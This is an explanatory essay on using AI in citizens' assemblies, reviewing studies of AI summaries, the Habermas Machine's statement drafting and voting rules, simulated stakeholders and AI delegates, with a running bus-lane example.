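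Under one of the study's two definitions of "minority", people counted as a minority if they said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The researchers used this definition for two questions, one on tariffs and one on AI, and gathered 1,000 new opinions on each. Neither definition simply means a view that few people hold.

The other method converted each opinion into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm then compared how crowded the space was around each opinion and around its 20 nearest neighbours. The most isolated tenth counted as a minority. On tariffs, the researchers did this separately for supporters, opponents and the undecided, to find unusual reasons rather than unpopular positions. One person in this minority liked tariffs because they "help restart conversations about race and ethnicity". The overlap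 between the people picked out by the two methods was below 10%.

Both groups got lower scores for representativeness. For people who considered themselves a minority, the gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For the isolated opinions, it averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers applied the second method to all ten questions, the average gap was 0.036, about 34 times the gap of 0.001 for opinions chosen at random.

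That ratio makes the problem sound bigger than it is. Randomly chosen groups should score almost the same, so nearly any real gap will be many times larger than the gap between them. The 0-to-1 score is a compressed version of a scale from −1 to 7, so 0.036 is about 0.3 of one step on the 1-to-5 scale that people used. An average can't show whether every minority opinion lost a little, or most lost nothing while about one in 14 fell from the top rating to the bottom. An assembly would worry much more about the second.

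The scores also depend on the evaluator, whose ratings of representativeness correlate with people's own at only about 0.5. It may fail to match an unusual opinion to a summary that covers it, which would exaggerate the gap. But the gap appeared for all 18 models, and also for people who felt they were in a minority but often expressed fairly ordinary views. The evidence that summaries represent minority opinions less well is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the gap.

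### Speaking order, language and party

The DeliberationBank researchers checked two models and found no sign that an opinion's place in the list affected how well the summary represented it. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) got a different result with parliamentary debates. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, they had five LLMs summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches. They compared several methods and produced 2,000 summaries, half from the original languages and half from official English translations.

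The researchers first needed a measure that could detect when a summary credited an opinion to the wrong person. In their example, John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste of money and Ringo prefers pastries. A summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72 on a standard measure, while an accurate paraphrase scored 0.62. The researchers then had another LLM reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and compared the result with the original. With this method, the swapped summary scored 0.50 and the paraphrase 0.56.

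When the models summarised a whole debate at once, speaking order made a large difference to how well they represented each speaker. Two Claude models represented early speakers best. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favoured the end of the debate and left out many speakers from the middle. Speaking order affected GPT-5 least. Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers did not significantly reduce the problem.

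Breaking the task into steps reduced the effect of speaking order. The model first summarised each speech under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. The effect shrank most when the model then summarised all the positions together, all the arguments together and so on, before writing the final text. An assembly could likewise have the AI summarise each table separately first, so that the tenth table of 20 isn't overlooked.

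Fixing the order effect exposed another bias. Phi-4 had originally left out so many speakers because of when they spoke that every party was poorly represented, and any difference between parties was too small to detect. Once the step-by-step method restored those speakers, Phi-4's summaries covered left-of-centre parties more fully than others. The Claude models' summaries did the same. An organiser who stopped testing after fixing the order effect would have missed this bias.

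Language mattered too, though less than speaking order. The AI's summaries tended to be less faithful to speeches in languages other than English, even when it worked from official English translations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that some meaning may have been lost in those translations, because the Parliament often translated through a third language. A speech in Estonian, for instance, might be translated twice before the AI summarised it. But the software that measured faithfulness also works less well in less common languages, so part of the difference may not be real.

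### From summary to report

The person who writes the final report has to shorten the material again, perhaps without returning to the transcripts. "She would accept the lane if the council moved the bay" can become "she accepts the lane", and she may then be counted as a supporter. In a study by He and colleagues, even strong models made subtle mistakes when they summarised a correct transcript, so another round of summarising can add errors even if the earlier steps went well.

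If each of the four steps kept nine in ten contributions intact, only about two-thirds would survive all four. In practice, the losses probably fall repeatedly on the same people. Someone who has an uncommon accent, gives an unusual reason and speaks in the middle of the discussion is more likely to have their contribution lost or distorted at several steps.

### What the summariser should do

People who summarise by hand lose things too, and they take much longer. *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), a post by MHCLG Digital, the UK housing ministry's digital team, describes a tool that summarised three planning consultations in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours for staff. Organisers can use some of the time they save to hold the AI to stricter standards.

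The AI should base its summary on counts of the opinions on each side. One way to get these is to ask the model to count them before it writes. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) tested this on older models, with mixed results. On one measure of how much the balance of opinion in a summary differed from that in its sources, GPT-4o mini improved from 30.8 to 27.3, but GPT-4o got slightly worse and a small Llama model got much worse.

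It seems safer to work out the balance of opinion separately and use the LLM only to put it into words. Aghaebe and colleagues did this with film reviews and got steadier results across models than when the LLM weighed the opinions itself. But their method looks for the overall verdict that conflicts least with the individual reviews, which in a group split eight to one could simply be "support". An assembly should therefore give the LLM the numbers on both sides. Those numbers must also reflect what people did. If three members spoke in favour and the rest said nothing, the summary should read "three members spoke in favour", not "the table agreed".

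A summary should include dissent and the reasons for it. Denise was the only one of the ten people to make the point about the taxi bay, but that doesn't make it less true. A summary can't include every passing remark, and people who give the same reason can share a sentence. But an objection that nobody has answered should stay in, even if only one person raised it.

The AI should label its own inferences. For example, "Other wheelchair users probably face the same problem" may be true and useful, but no participant said it. The AI could mark it as its own addition or, better, put it to the group as a question.

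Each claim in an AI summary should link to its source. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes VoicesView, a tool that summarises residents' comments at council meetings in Ann Arbor and Seattle. Every statement in its summaries links to the transcript of a comment and the matching point in the video, so a reader who suspects an error, such as "can" in place of "can't", can check the recording.

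Such links help readers check what is in a summary, but not what is missing. VoicesView summarises ten comments at a time, from a collection of 647 in Ann Arbor. Organisers could also publish a list that links each contribution to the summary sentence that covers it, or marks it "not included", so that Denise could look up her own remark.

Speakers should be able to correct an AI's record of what they said before anyone uses it. MHCLG Digital reports that people responding to a planning consultation in Greater Cambridge can see an AI summary of their comment and amend it before they submit it. A system built by He and colleagues lets people correct the record of who said what while a meeting is under way. In a test with simulated corrections, it cut the speaking time credited to the wrong person by about half.

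Review by facilitators, as in Esch-sur-Alzette, is useful, but Denise knows best whether "parking" captures her point. She should also decide whether the summary mentions her wheelchair, since this could identify her in a group of ten. Members need to see the combined summary as well, because an accurately summarised comment can still disappear when the AI merges it with others. Each member only has to confirm that the combined summary reports their own part correctly, not agree with the whole text as they would for a statement meant for joint approval.

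## AI that drafts a statement the group can share

A group statement is harder to write than a summary because every member has to be able to accept it. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind tested in 2023, automates most of the usual cycle of drafting, criticism and revision. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes the system, and much of the later work on AI drafting builds on or criticizes it.

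The Habermas Machine is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, as its designers read him, thought that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The designers took its method from caucus mediation, in which a mediator talks to each party privately and then proposes terms to all of them.

### From five opinions to one statement

Suppose five people are considering whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each has five minutes to write an opinion in private. In the experiments, these opinions averaged 65 words.

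One language model reads all five opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. A second model, the reward model, uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the 16. The system combines the five predicted rankings in a simulated election and keeps the winner. It repeats this procedure to produce a few winners, which it shows to the group. The researchers had trained both models on statements, ratings and rankings from earlier participants.

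The members then rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to write a new set of statements, and the members rank those too. Finally, they say which of the two winners they prefer. A round takes about 15 minutes. Members know that an algorithm writes the statements.

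The reward model's predictions eliminate most of the candidate statements before members see them. If the model predicts a member's opinion incorrectly, it casts the wrong vote for that person. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues warn that this may happen more often to people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. They suggest letting members see and correct the predictions.

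### How the Schulze method picks a winner

Both the simulated election and the real one use the Schulze method, which combines rankings by counting, for every pair of statements, how many people rank one above the other. A statement that beats every other statement head-to-head wins.

Sometimes no statement beats every other one head to head. Suppose that among seven people, A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The Schulze method then compares chains of victories, giving each chain the strength of its weakest victory. A's chain to C through B has a strength of 5, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 4, so A ranks above C. A's direct victory over B has a strength of 5, while B's chain to A through C has a strength of 4, so A also ranks above B and wins.

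The designers chose the Schulze method because a language model tends to write several versions of the same idea. If ten people each vote for one favourite, and the six who want a compromise split evenly between two near-identical wordings, a rival statement with four votes wins. The Schulze method compares statements in pairs, so the rival loses to each wording by 6 to 4. Voting theorists call this resistance to vote-splitting "independence of clones".

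### How people responded to the statements

Tessler and colleagues recruited 5,734 UK adults, some to provide training data and the rest for a series of experiments. One experiment compared the AI with human mediators in 75 groups of six. In each group, a randomly chosen member wrote a statement for the other five and was promised a bonus if the group preferred it. Members saw this statement next to the AI's and preferred the AI's 56% of the time.

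The AI's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' averaged 105, but members still endorsed the AI's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no difference in how well they included the minority's. The human mediators had received instructions but were not professionals, so the 56% preference for the AI's statements is a modest lead over amateurs. The AI's advantage in speed was much larger, since it took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

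The critiques improved the statements. In the three main experiments, with 1,692 participants, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put effort into the revision. To test this, the researchers had another 50 groups write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. Members ranked the statements that drew on their critiques higher.

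Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured this by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In the first main experiment, the proportion of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

For comparison, members of 75 groups read and rated one another's opinions without seeing a group statement. Their scores did not change, so reading other people's opinions doesn't seem to be enough to bring a group together. But they couldn't reply to one another, so the experiment does not show that the AI works better than a conversation. Groups also converged in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that a good compromise text can have this effect whoever writes it.

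#### Majorities and minorities

To find out whose opinions the statements reflected, the researchers used embeddings to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They calculated which mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched each statement's position. In groups that began divided, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, more than the minority's share of the group. The researchers think the first statement tended to appeal to the majority, which prompted the minority to object.

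This is encouraging, but 0.36 is an average, and some groups' statements may have ignored the minority altogether. The line also shows only which side a statement leans towards, so a statement about the bus lane could be at exactly the right point on it without mentioning Denise's taxi bay.

Members' own views moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of the divided rounds, and the minority grew in 20 to 26%.

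#### A virtual citizens' assembly

The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people selected to represent the UK population by the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organises lotteries for assemblies. The participants met online for three one-hour sessions and considered nine questions, without the expert testimony that a real assembly would have. Again, they endorsed the statements and their groups became less divided.

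Opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

The AI could have steered participants towards these shifts. The researchers tested whether groups moved further towards "agree" when the AI's statements leaned that way. They found no statistically significant link and concluded that the AI's bias did not cause the shifts. That conclusion is too strong, because their estimate was positive (0.11, with a standard error of 0.07) and a modest effect remains possible. Every group in this assembly used the AI, so the researchers also cannot separate its influence from the effect of spending an hour thinking about the questions.

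### A winner that two members like least

Even a perfect prediction of everyone's ranking leaves open how to combine the rankings. Suppose five residents are choosing among three statements about the bus lane:

- **A:** Build the lane as planned.
- **B:** Build the lane, but first move the wheelchair-taxi bay round the corner.
- **C:** Leave the street as it is.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
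|---|---|---|---|
| Three | A | B | C |
| Two | C | B | A |

A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so the Schulze method selects it. But two of the five residents rank A last, and none rank B last. If the purpose is to find a text everyone can share, B looks better.

An alternative, used in an earlier version of the Habermas Machine, is to predict how strongly each member agrees with each statement. Its designers compared a utilitarian rule, which weighs everyone's scores equally, with a rule named after the philosopher John Rawls, which is based only on the least satisfied member's score. Say the three residents in the majority give A, B and C scores of 7, 6 and 2 out of 10, and the other two give them 1, 6 and 8. B wins under both rules, because it has the highest total (30, against 23 for A and 22 for C) and its lowest score is 6, against 1 for A and 2 for C.

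But with scores, people can gain by exaggerating. If the majority writes as though B were intolerable, and the system lowers their scores for B to 1 and raises their scores for A to 10, A wins with 32 points. Tessler and colleagues give this as a reason for using rankings, along with the difficulty of comparing how strong different people's preferences are.

### Giving minorities the power to block

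In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue that the Schulze method is the wrong way to find common ground because it lets even a slim majority override everyone else. They keep the rankings but propose selecting a statement from the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981.

Under this rule, a coalition of members can block a statement if the share of statements they all prefer to it is larger than the share of members outside the coalition. In symbols, *t* of the *n* members can block a statement if they all rank *s* of the *m* statements above it and *s/m* > 1 − *t/n*. The core contains every statement that no coalition can block.

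In the bus-lane example, the two residents who dislike A prefer both B and C to it. That is two-thirds of the statements, more than the three-fifths of residents outside their coalition, so they can block A. The other three residents prefer A and B to C. They can block C because two-thirds is more than the two-fifths of residents outside their coalition. Nobody can block B. The three residents prefer only A to it, and one-third is less than two-fifths. The two residents prefer only C to it, and one-third is less than three-fifths.

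The rule gives every coalition some power, and larger coalitions more. A coalition of 30% can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. This applies in every group, whereas the weight of 0.36 in the Habermas Machine's revised statements is only an average. A minority can't block everything, because at least one statement in any finite list survives.

#### Who writes the candidates

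The minority's protection depends on which statements are on the list. Suppose the AI writes five versions of A and one each of B and C. The three residents in the majority prefer all five versions of A to B. That is five-sevenths of the list, which is more than two-fifths, so they can now block B, and only versions of A survive. An AI that repeats the majority's favourite idea would take away the minority's protection without anyone changing their mind. The Schulze method is less vulnerable to this repetition, but it had already chosen A.

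Chooi and colleagues point out that ignoring repetition has a drawback too. Suppose an AI writes 99 neutral statements that everyone considers interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slim majority prefers the insulting statement, the Schulze method selects it, because the 99 alternatives count for no more than one. Under the veto rule, a minority of 10% can block it, because they prefer 99% of the statements to it, and that exceeds the 90% of members outside their group.

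The veto rule therefore needs a fair mix of candidate statements. The 2024 system prevented exact duplicates but did nothing else to ensure a fair mix. In their experiments, Chooi and colleagues had an LLM write each statement from the perspective of a randomly chosen voter. A small group could similarly ask for an equal number of drafts based on each member's opinion.

They also adapted the rule for cases where an AI could write endless statements. Their procedure draws a large sample of statements, picks a member at random, removes that member's least favourite statement, and repeats this with newly drawn members until one statement is left. In simulations with AI-generated voters, it came close to meeting the veto standard, while the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short. But by the formula in their proof, guaranteeing a 95% chance of coming within ten percentage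 points of the standard takes nearly 11,000 statements. No table of residents could judge that many, so a reward model would have to make most of the rejections, and its errors could again affect the result. Organisers can check the rule exactly for the few drafts that members rank themselves.

Groups can also choose how strongly to protect minorities. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) presents a family of voting rules with a setting that strengthens minority protection but weakens the guarantee that the result suits the group as a whole. How much this choice matters depends on the pattern of opinion. In simulations for *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a majority threshold approved at least one option that failed a test of minority protection in 68 of 100 elections of one kind, but in no elections of another kind.

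### Whether agreement is the right goal

Some philosophers object to having AI draft shared statements at all. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), accepts that AI can help people deliberate but doubts that a "generator of consensus" is the right way. As Zaghouani (2026) explains the argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, the designers misread Habermas. Habermas thought that people who reason together have to be open to agreement, since otherwise they would only be trying to impose their will, but he was describing the attitude people bring to a discussion, not a measure of whether it succeeded. A group that learns exactly why it disagrees may have deliberated well, and a system that searches for the most acceptable text may hide those reasons.

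The 2024 paper replies that a group statement need not express a single view. It can describe a range of opinions, and members may endorse it because they think the process was fair, even if they don't agree with all of it. Most groups in the first main experiment still had members on both sides at the end, so the procedure did not force everyone to agree.

This answers only part of the objection. The system still selects statements by predicted endorsement, and people can endorse a vague one because it avoids the dispute. All five residents could accept "The council should make the high street work for everyone", but the council would learn nothing from it about the lane. The veto rule wouldn't prevent this, because nobody would have a strong reason to block it. Tessler and colleagues found the statements informative in groups of five, but they concede in their 2026 follow-up that larger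 groups might get short, bland ones.

The follow-up suggests dividing a large group into small ones. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, each with its own statement. The system would look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and then among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the text at every level, but grouping people in layers can magnify a majority's power. If each level simply followed its majority, 216 of the 1,000 residents could decide the outcome, with six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters.

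Only recommendations with broad support go into an assembly's report, so looking for wording that more people can accept is a normal part of writing them. The danger is in starting before members have understood their differences, or in treating the AI's text as the group's decision. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, recommend using such texts as "compasses", which show a group possible directions, and warn against making them binding. They argue that a group has no single will that a better algorithm could uncover, because what people want depends partly on how they are asked.

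### Whether the designers' choices are political

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the Habermas Machine builds in a narrow idea of democracy while being presented as neutral. Its designers judge it by efficiency, fairness and scalability, each of which involves a choice even though it sounds uncontroversial. For instance, the process is quick partly because it leaves out the stage where members argue with one another. Members act at only four points, twice to write and twice to evaluate what the AI has written.

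The designers also controlled the agenda. They wrote 175 sample questions, had an LLM generate thousands more, and removed those they thought might provoke offensive comments. One sample question was whether it would be a good idea to "further increase taxes for corporations", which could imply that these taxes had already gone up. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that the system doesn't require designers to choose the questions, because a group could bring its own.

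His criticism of the voting rule is partly out of date. He describes the system's idea of fairness as utilitarian, which fits the earlier, score-based version but doesn't fit the Schulze method. His broader point still holds, because the same five residents, with the same preferences, get A under one rule and B under another, and no technical test can show which result is fairer.

A human mediator makes similar choices, often without noticing. Tessler and colleagues argue in their follow-up that an explicit voting rule is easier to see and change, and that designers could adjust it to give minorities more weight. This helps only if the group knows about the rule and has a say in it. Organisers should therefore explain the options with an example like the bus lane and let members choose before the AI writes anything, because members who have seen the drafts will know which rule favours their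 side.

### Members who never meet

In the experiments, people read statements about the group's views but never spoke to the group. *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), a response to the *Science* paper, argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. Someone who reads that "some members worry about access" hasn't had to look at Denise while arguing for the lane, and can't ask her whether a bay round the corner would work.

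When people write in private, they may be more honest because nobody at the table can judge them, and a confident speaker can't dominate. Tessler and colleagues mention both benefits but accept that their procedure loses body language and the chance to build relationships. They add in the follow-up that a policy may be harder to carry out if the people who agreed to it don't trust one another. Their experiments did not test this or compare the system with a live discussion.

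An assembly can combine discussion with AI drafting. Members can first discuss the issue at their tables, then write down their views privately, and then discuss the AI's drafts. The follow-up suggests that a human facilitator could edit the drafts before the group sees them. This keeps a person involved, but the facilitator's edits could also favour a side, so members should be able to see the originals.

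### Options, dissent and the right to refuse

A drafting system should give the group several statements that differ in substance, because four wordings of the majority's view don't offer a real choice. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes how generative social choice, a line of research with this aim, uses language models to produce a set of statements that represents participants in proportion to their numbers. The bus-lane group might receive A, B and C together, with the number of people who support each. Members could then see what they still have to settle.

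Members should also be able to add their own draft and have it compete on equal terms. *Habermolt* (2026) provides a precedent by letting AI agents that represent absent people submit a statement if they judge that an important position is missing.

Each draft should show where members still disagree. Zaghouani proposes that every statement include a "tension" line naming the unresolved conflict. For statement B, that line could read, "Two of us would rather leave the street as it is, because we don't think faster buses justify losing the parking." The two residents should approve that sentence themselves, since the majority has little reason to put their case well.

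Zaghouani would also link each clause to the contributions behind it. To check a link, the system would remove a contribution and rewrite the clause. If the clause stays the same, that contribution probably had little influence on it. Members could challenge up to three clauses in each round, and those whose views had little representation could challenge more. Nobody has yet tried this design on a real group, and three challenges may be too few for a long text. But it would give Denise a way to object if a draft said she supported the lane and left out her condition.

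The ballot should always include "none of these". In the last step of the Habermas Machine's procedure, members chose between two AI-written statements. Someone who disliked both still had to prefer one, so a preference for the revised draft doesn't mean that the group accepted it. If members reject every draft, they should decide whether to ask for new ones, write the text themselves or report that they could not agree. The system should not keep producing drafts until people are too tired to refuse. Members should also be free to rewrite a winning draft before they vote on it as a recommendation, whichever rule the system used to select it.

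## AI that speaks for people who are absent

If Denise had stayed at home, no summary or draft from the bus-lane group would have mentioned her taxi bay, because nobody else had thought of it. Every assembly leaves out most of the people its recommendations will affect. Developers have tried to use LLMs to speak for some of these absent people, in two ways that differ in who can correct the AI.

An absent person could correct an AI delegate that spoke for them, but nobody has the authority to correct a simulated stakeholder, such as an invented wheelchair user. Real wheelchair users might disagree about what the character should say.

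### The Empty Chair trial

Some therapists have clients talk to an empty chair as though an absent person were in it. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, describe an AI version of this for citizens' assemblies. They tried it at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how their university should meet its climate targets. The organisers did not choose members by lottery, so most already cared about sustainability, and no university staff took part.

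The students worked in groups of four or five to prepare questions for a panel of experts. For the first half hour, the tool only transcribed their discussion. A facilitator then had it use the transcript to create three characters whose perspectives were missing. GPT-4o gave each character a name, job, income, political leaning and life story, and was instructed to give at least one of them little interest in sustainability. The students picked a character, and the tool wrote what that character would agree with, dispute and find missing in the students' discussion. It could also write a question from the character for the experts.

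Students rated the activity 6.16 for sparking discussion of missing perspectives and 5.61 for usefulness, on what appears to be a seven-point scale. The AI's questions scored lowest, at 5.42. Some groups adapted its questions about what green policies would cost small businesses and sent them to the panel. But groups rejected most of the AI's questions, which students called too general or already covered. That may be partly because the model had instructions to keep its questions "relatively general".

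The students also reported more empathy towards people who disagreed with them about sustainability, with their average rating rising from 4.84 before the assembly to 5.53 after the first day. But they had spent much of that day talking to one another, and there was no comparison group that went without the tool, so Fulay and Roy don't credit the tool with the change. They also didn't compare the tool with ordinary role-play, or ask any shop owners or maintenance staff whether the characters were believable.

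### How well simulated people match real ones

*Mind the Gaps* (2026) and other recent work use the terms "misportrayal" and "flattening" for two things that can go wrong when AI speaks for absent people. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) illustrated both with four LLMs, 3,200 human participants and 16 identities. Misportrayal, as *Mind the Gaps* explains it, means that the model gives an outsider's view of a group. For example, a simulated wheelchair user might talk about courage when a real one would talk about kerbs. Flattening means that the model makes everyone in a group sound alike.

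Caricature exaggerates whatever marks a group as different. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five LLMs and found that up to 10.5% of the self-descriptions and biographies for Hispanic characters were not in English, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial group. Researchers at Penn State compared more than 1,500 AI characters with real people from similar backgrounds and found that the AI used more of the stereotyped language often applied to minorities.

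Newer models still have trouble representing groups. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 640 simulated Koreans eight policy questions from national surveys. With GPT-6-sol, the share choosing an answer differed from the real share by an average of 29 percentage points within each demographic group. For example, nearly all the simulated Koreans preferred flexible work to better-paid parental leave, while the real figure was 61%.

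The characters did no better at showing how groups differ. When one group in the survey favoured a policy more than another, the characters matched the direction of that difference in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. They were also too alike. Two characters of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people.

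Jang and colleagues then simulated a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. They gave six LLMs the age, sex, province, occupation and party of 498 real respondents. Before any discussion, 57% of the real panel members who took a side wanted to finish the reactors. The models' figures ranged from 29% to 89%. The real panel's final three-day session left support almost unchanged at 59%, but all six simulations ended with a majority against finishing the reactors.

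Results were similar when the simulated characters couldn't see one another's messages, so a large part of their change of mind didn't depend on what the others had said, even though the discussions looked convincing and the characters answered one another. The simulation was also much simpler than the real event, which had experts and moderators, and it gave each character only five personal details. Longer interviews might produce better characters, but an assembly can't interview a stakeholder it has invented.

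#### One identity at a time

People belong to several groups at once. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) tests whether eight LLMs can take this into account, using 15 large US surveys. A model makes one pattern of errors when it answers as Black Americans and another when it answers as Republicans. If it uses both identities when it answers as Black Republicans, its errors should combine the two patterns.

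Instead, one pattern alone was the better match in 75 to 82% of cases. Random variation would produce some such cases even if a model combined identities perfectly, so the researchers worked out how many to expect. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure would be about 40% if it combined identities perfectly and 84% if it always dropped one. The actual figure was 78%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, had similar results on a smaller set of questions.

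The models were especially likely to drop race and religion, which often affect real opinions most. GPT-4o-mini tended to drop minority identities, such as Black or Jewish, and keep White. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found simulated answers least trustworthy for racial groups. Replacing a character's entire demographic identity barely changed the model's answers.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that simulated answers varied too much within each group, which contradicts the usual account of flattening on this point. Jang and colleagues found the answers too similar, possibly because they prompted the model differently. Rennard and Xypolopoulos mostly had a model estimate how 1,000 people would answer, which lets it spread its guesses across different answers. Jang and colleagues had it answer as one character at a time, which is closer to what a simulated stakeholder does.

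It is also unclear which groups AI represents least accurately. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found larger errors for more specific or less common groups. But surveys include few people from small groups, so the figures used to check the AI's answers are themselves uncertain. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos corrected for this, AI was no less accurate for unusual combinations, such as Republican atheists, than for typical ones. Earlier research described in *Population Fidelity* (2026) found that the groups a model favours vary arbitrarily with the model and topic. So organisers can't assume that any particular AI character will be reliable.

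Most of these studies tested how well LLMs predict people's opinions, but an assembly mainly needs to hear points it has missed. An LLM that can't predict whether wheelchair users support a bus lane might still produce a useful question, such as where their taxis would stop. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated discussions to bring out arguments, but say they had no way to test how well this works. Members can check a point about taxi bays by looking at the street, which they can't do for a claim about what wheelchair users want.

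### Whether a simulated voice is better than none

The case for simulated stakeholders is that an assembly can't seat everyone, and members can't consider an objection that nobody raises. Like-minded groups may also become more extreme. Fulay and Roy cite an experiment in Colorado in which liberals moved further left and conservatives further right after each group talked among themselves. Even a crude simulated stakeholder might interrupt this, and members can ignore its bad arguments.

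The argument against using AI characters is that organisers who can generate a cleaner or shopkeeper in seconds have less reason to pay for a real one's time and childcare. One student in the trial feared that the tool would be "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". Fulay and Roy share this worry, and add that a weak character could make members think less of the view it is meant to represent. They didn't test whether organisers with such a tool invite fewer people, so the danger is plausible but unproven.

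A simulated voice is better than none only if no real person could have come. The university's maintenance staff worked on the same campus as the students, and one of them might have been able to spare an hour. The tool may have been most useful for showing that they were missing. An assembly that meets over several weekends could run the tool after the first one, then invite people from the groups it identifies. Members can already call extra speakers, so this needs no new procedure.

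Organisers should use AI to simulate a stakeholder only if they have tried to find a real person and failed, or if members discover a gap too late to invite anyone. They should publish whom they tried to invite and why nobody came, which would make it harder to use the AI as an excuse for not looking for real people.

#### Rivers and animals

Some of those affected by an assembly's decisions, such as plants and animals, can never attend. At an assembly about the river in Mechelen, Belgium, each member represented a plant, bird or other animal and toured the river by boat, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why local governments are tuning in to nature's voices in public consultations* (2025). The assembly recommended rewilding 30% of the banks.

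AI has spoken for nature mostly outside deliberative forums. Belgium's Bosland national park has an AI avatar that argues for its biodiversity. Participedia's *Nature Perspectives* describes a system that lets museum visitors talk to simulated animals and plants. Its founder hopes to eventually use it in decision-making. These examples offer no evidence of how an AI speaking for a river would affect an assembly, but they show that people can imagine some of these perspectives themselves. However, Fulay and Roy built their tool after watching students struggle to play assigned characters.

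### What a simulated stakeholder may say

A simulated stakeholder should raise points without claiming to be the absent group. For example, it could say, "Some wheelchair users need a taxi that can lower its ramp at the kerb. Where would it stop?" Participants can answer that question. If it said, "As a wheelchair user, I oppose this lane", it would be making a claim about what wheelchair users think, which LLMs often get wrong. One student in the Empty Chair trial wanted the tool to drop the characters and just list the missing points.

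Other students liked the characters' life stories because they made the problems feel real. But the AI should never invent lived experience. Assemblies give weight to personal testimony because the speaker went through what they describe. If an AI character describes missing a hospital appointment because her taxi couldn't stop, the invented story may move members as much as real testimony would. Clearly labelling it as fiction doesn't solve this, since people can be moved by stories they know are made up. If members need to hear about such experiences, organisers can collect real accounts and have the AI quote them with permission.

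People from the group should check the AI's points before members see them. For the bus lane, organisers could send the list to several wheelchair users, who would correct mistakes and add what the AI had missed. One reviewer isn't enough, because someone who drives may not think of the taxi bay. If a point comes up during a live session, reviewers can check it afterwards, as long as members hear about any corrections before they vote. Reviewers may also be willing to speak to the assembly themselves, which would then no longer need the AI character.

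### What makes a delegate faithful

A delegate has a real person to match, but it's not obvious what it should match. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that it need not copy the person's words. It should lead the group to a result that is worth as much to the participants as the one they would have reached with the person there. Their measure of a delegate's error is:

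max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) with the person], E[Q(ω) with the delegate] )

Here ω is the outcome, Q is its value to the participants, and τ is the procedure that turns contributions into an outcome. E is the average over many runs, and L is the size of the difference between the two averages. "Max" means the delegate is scored on its worst case. Denise might write "Don't take away my ramp space" while her delegate writes "Move the taxi bay first", but the delegate has done its job if the group reaches an equally good decision either way.

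Jarrett and colleagues tested this idea with data from the Habermas Machine experiments. They trained models to act as delegates using 1,332 group discussions, then tested them on 330 others with new people and new questions. Each delegate read a person's opinion and the draft group statement, then wrote a critique on that person's behalf. When trained delegates replaced everyone's critiques, the revised statements had about the same predicted approval as those based on the real critiques. Untrained models did significantly worse.

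But a delegate can leave out a person's main point and still do well on this test. One participant had worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained delegate wrote only that it agreed with the draft, which it said "captures the nuances of the issue well". The larger one included the worry. Jarrett and colleagues observed that the drafting system tends to disregard unusual critiques. If the system would have ignored Denise's objection anyway, a delegate that left it out would score just as well on the test.

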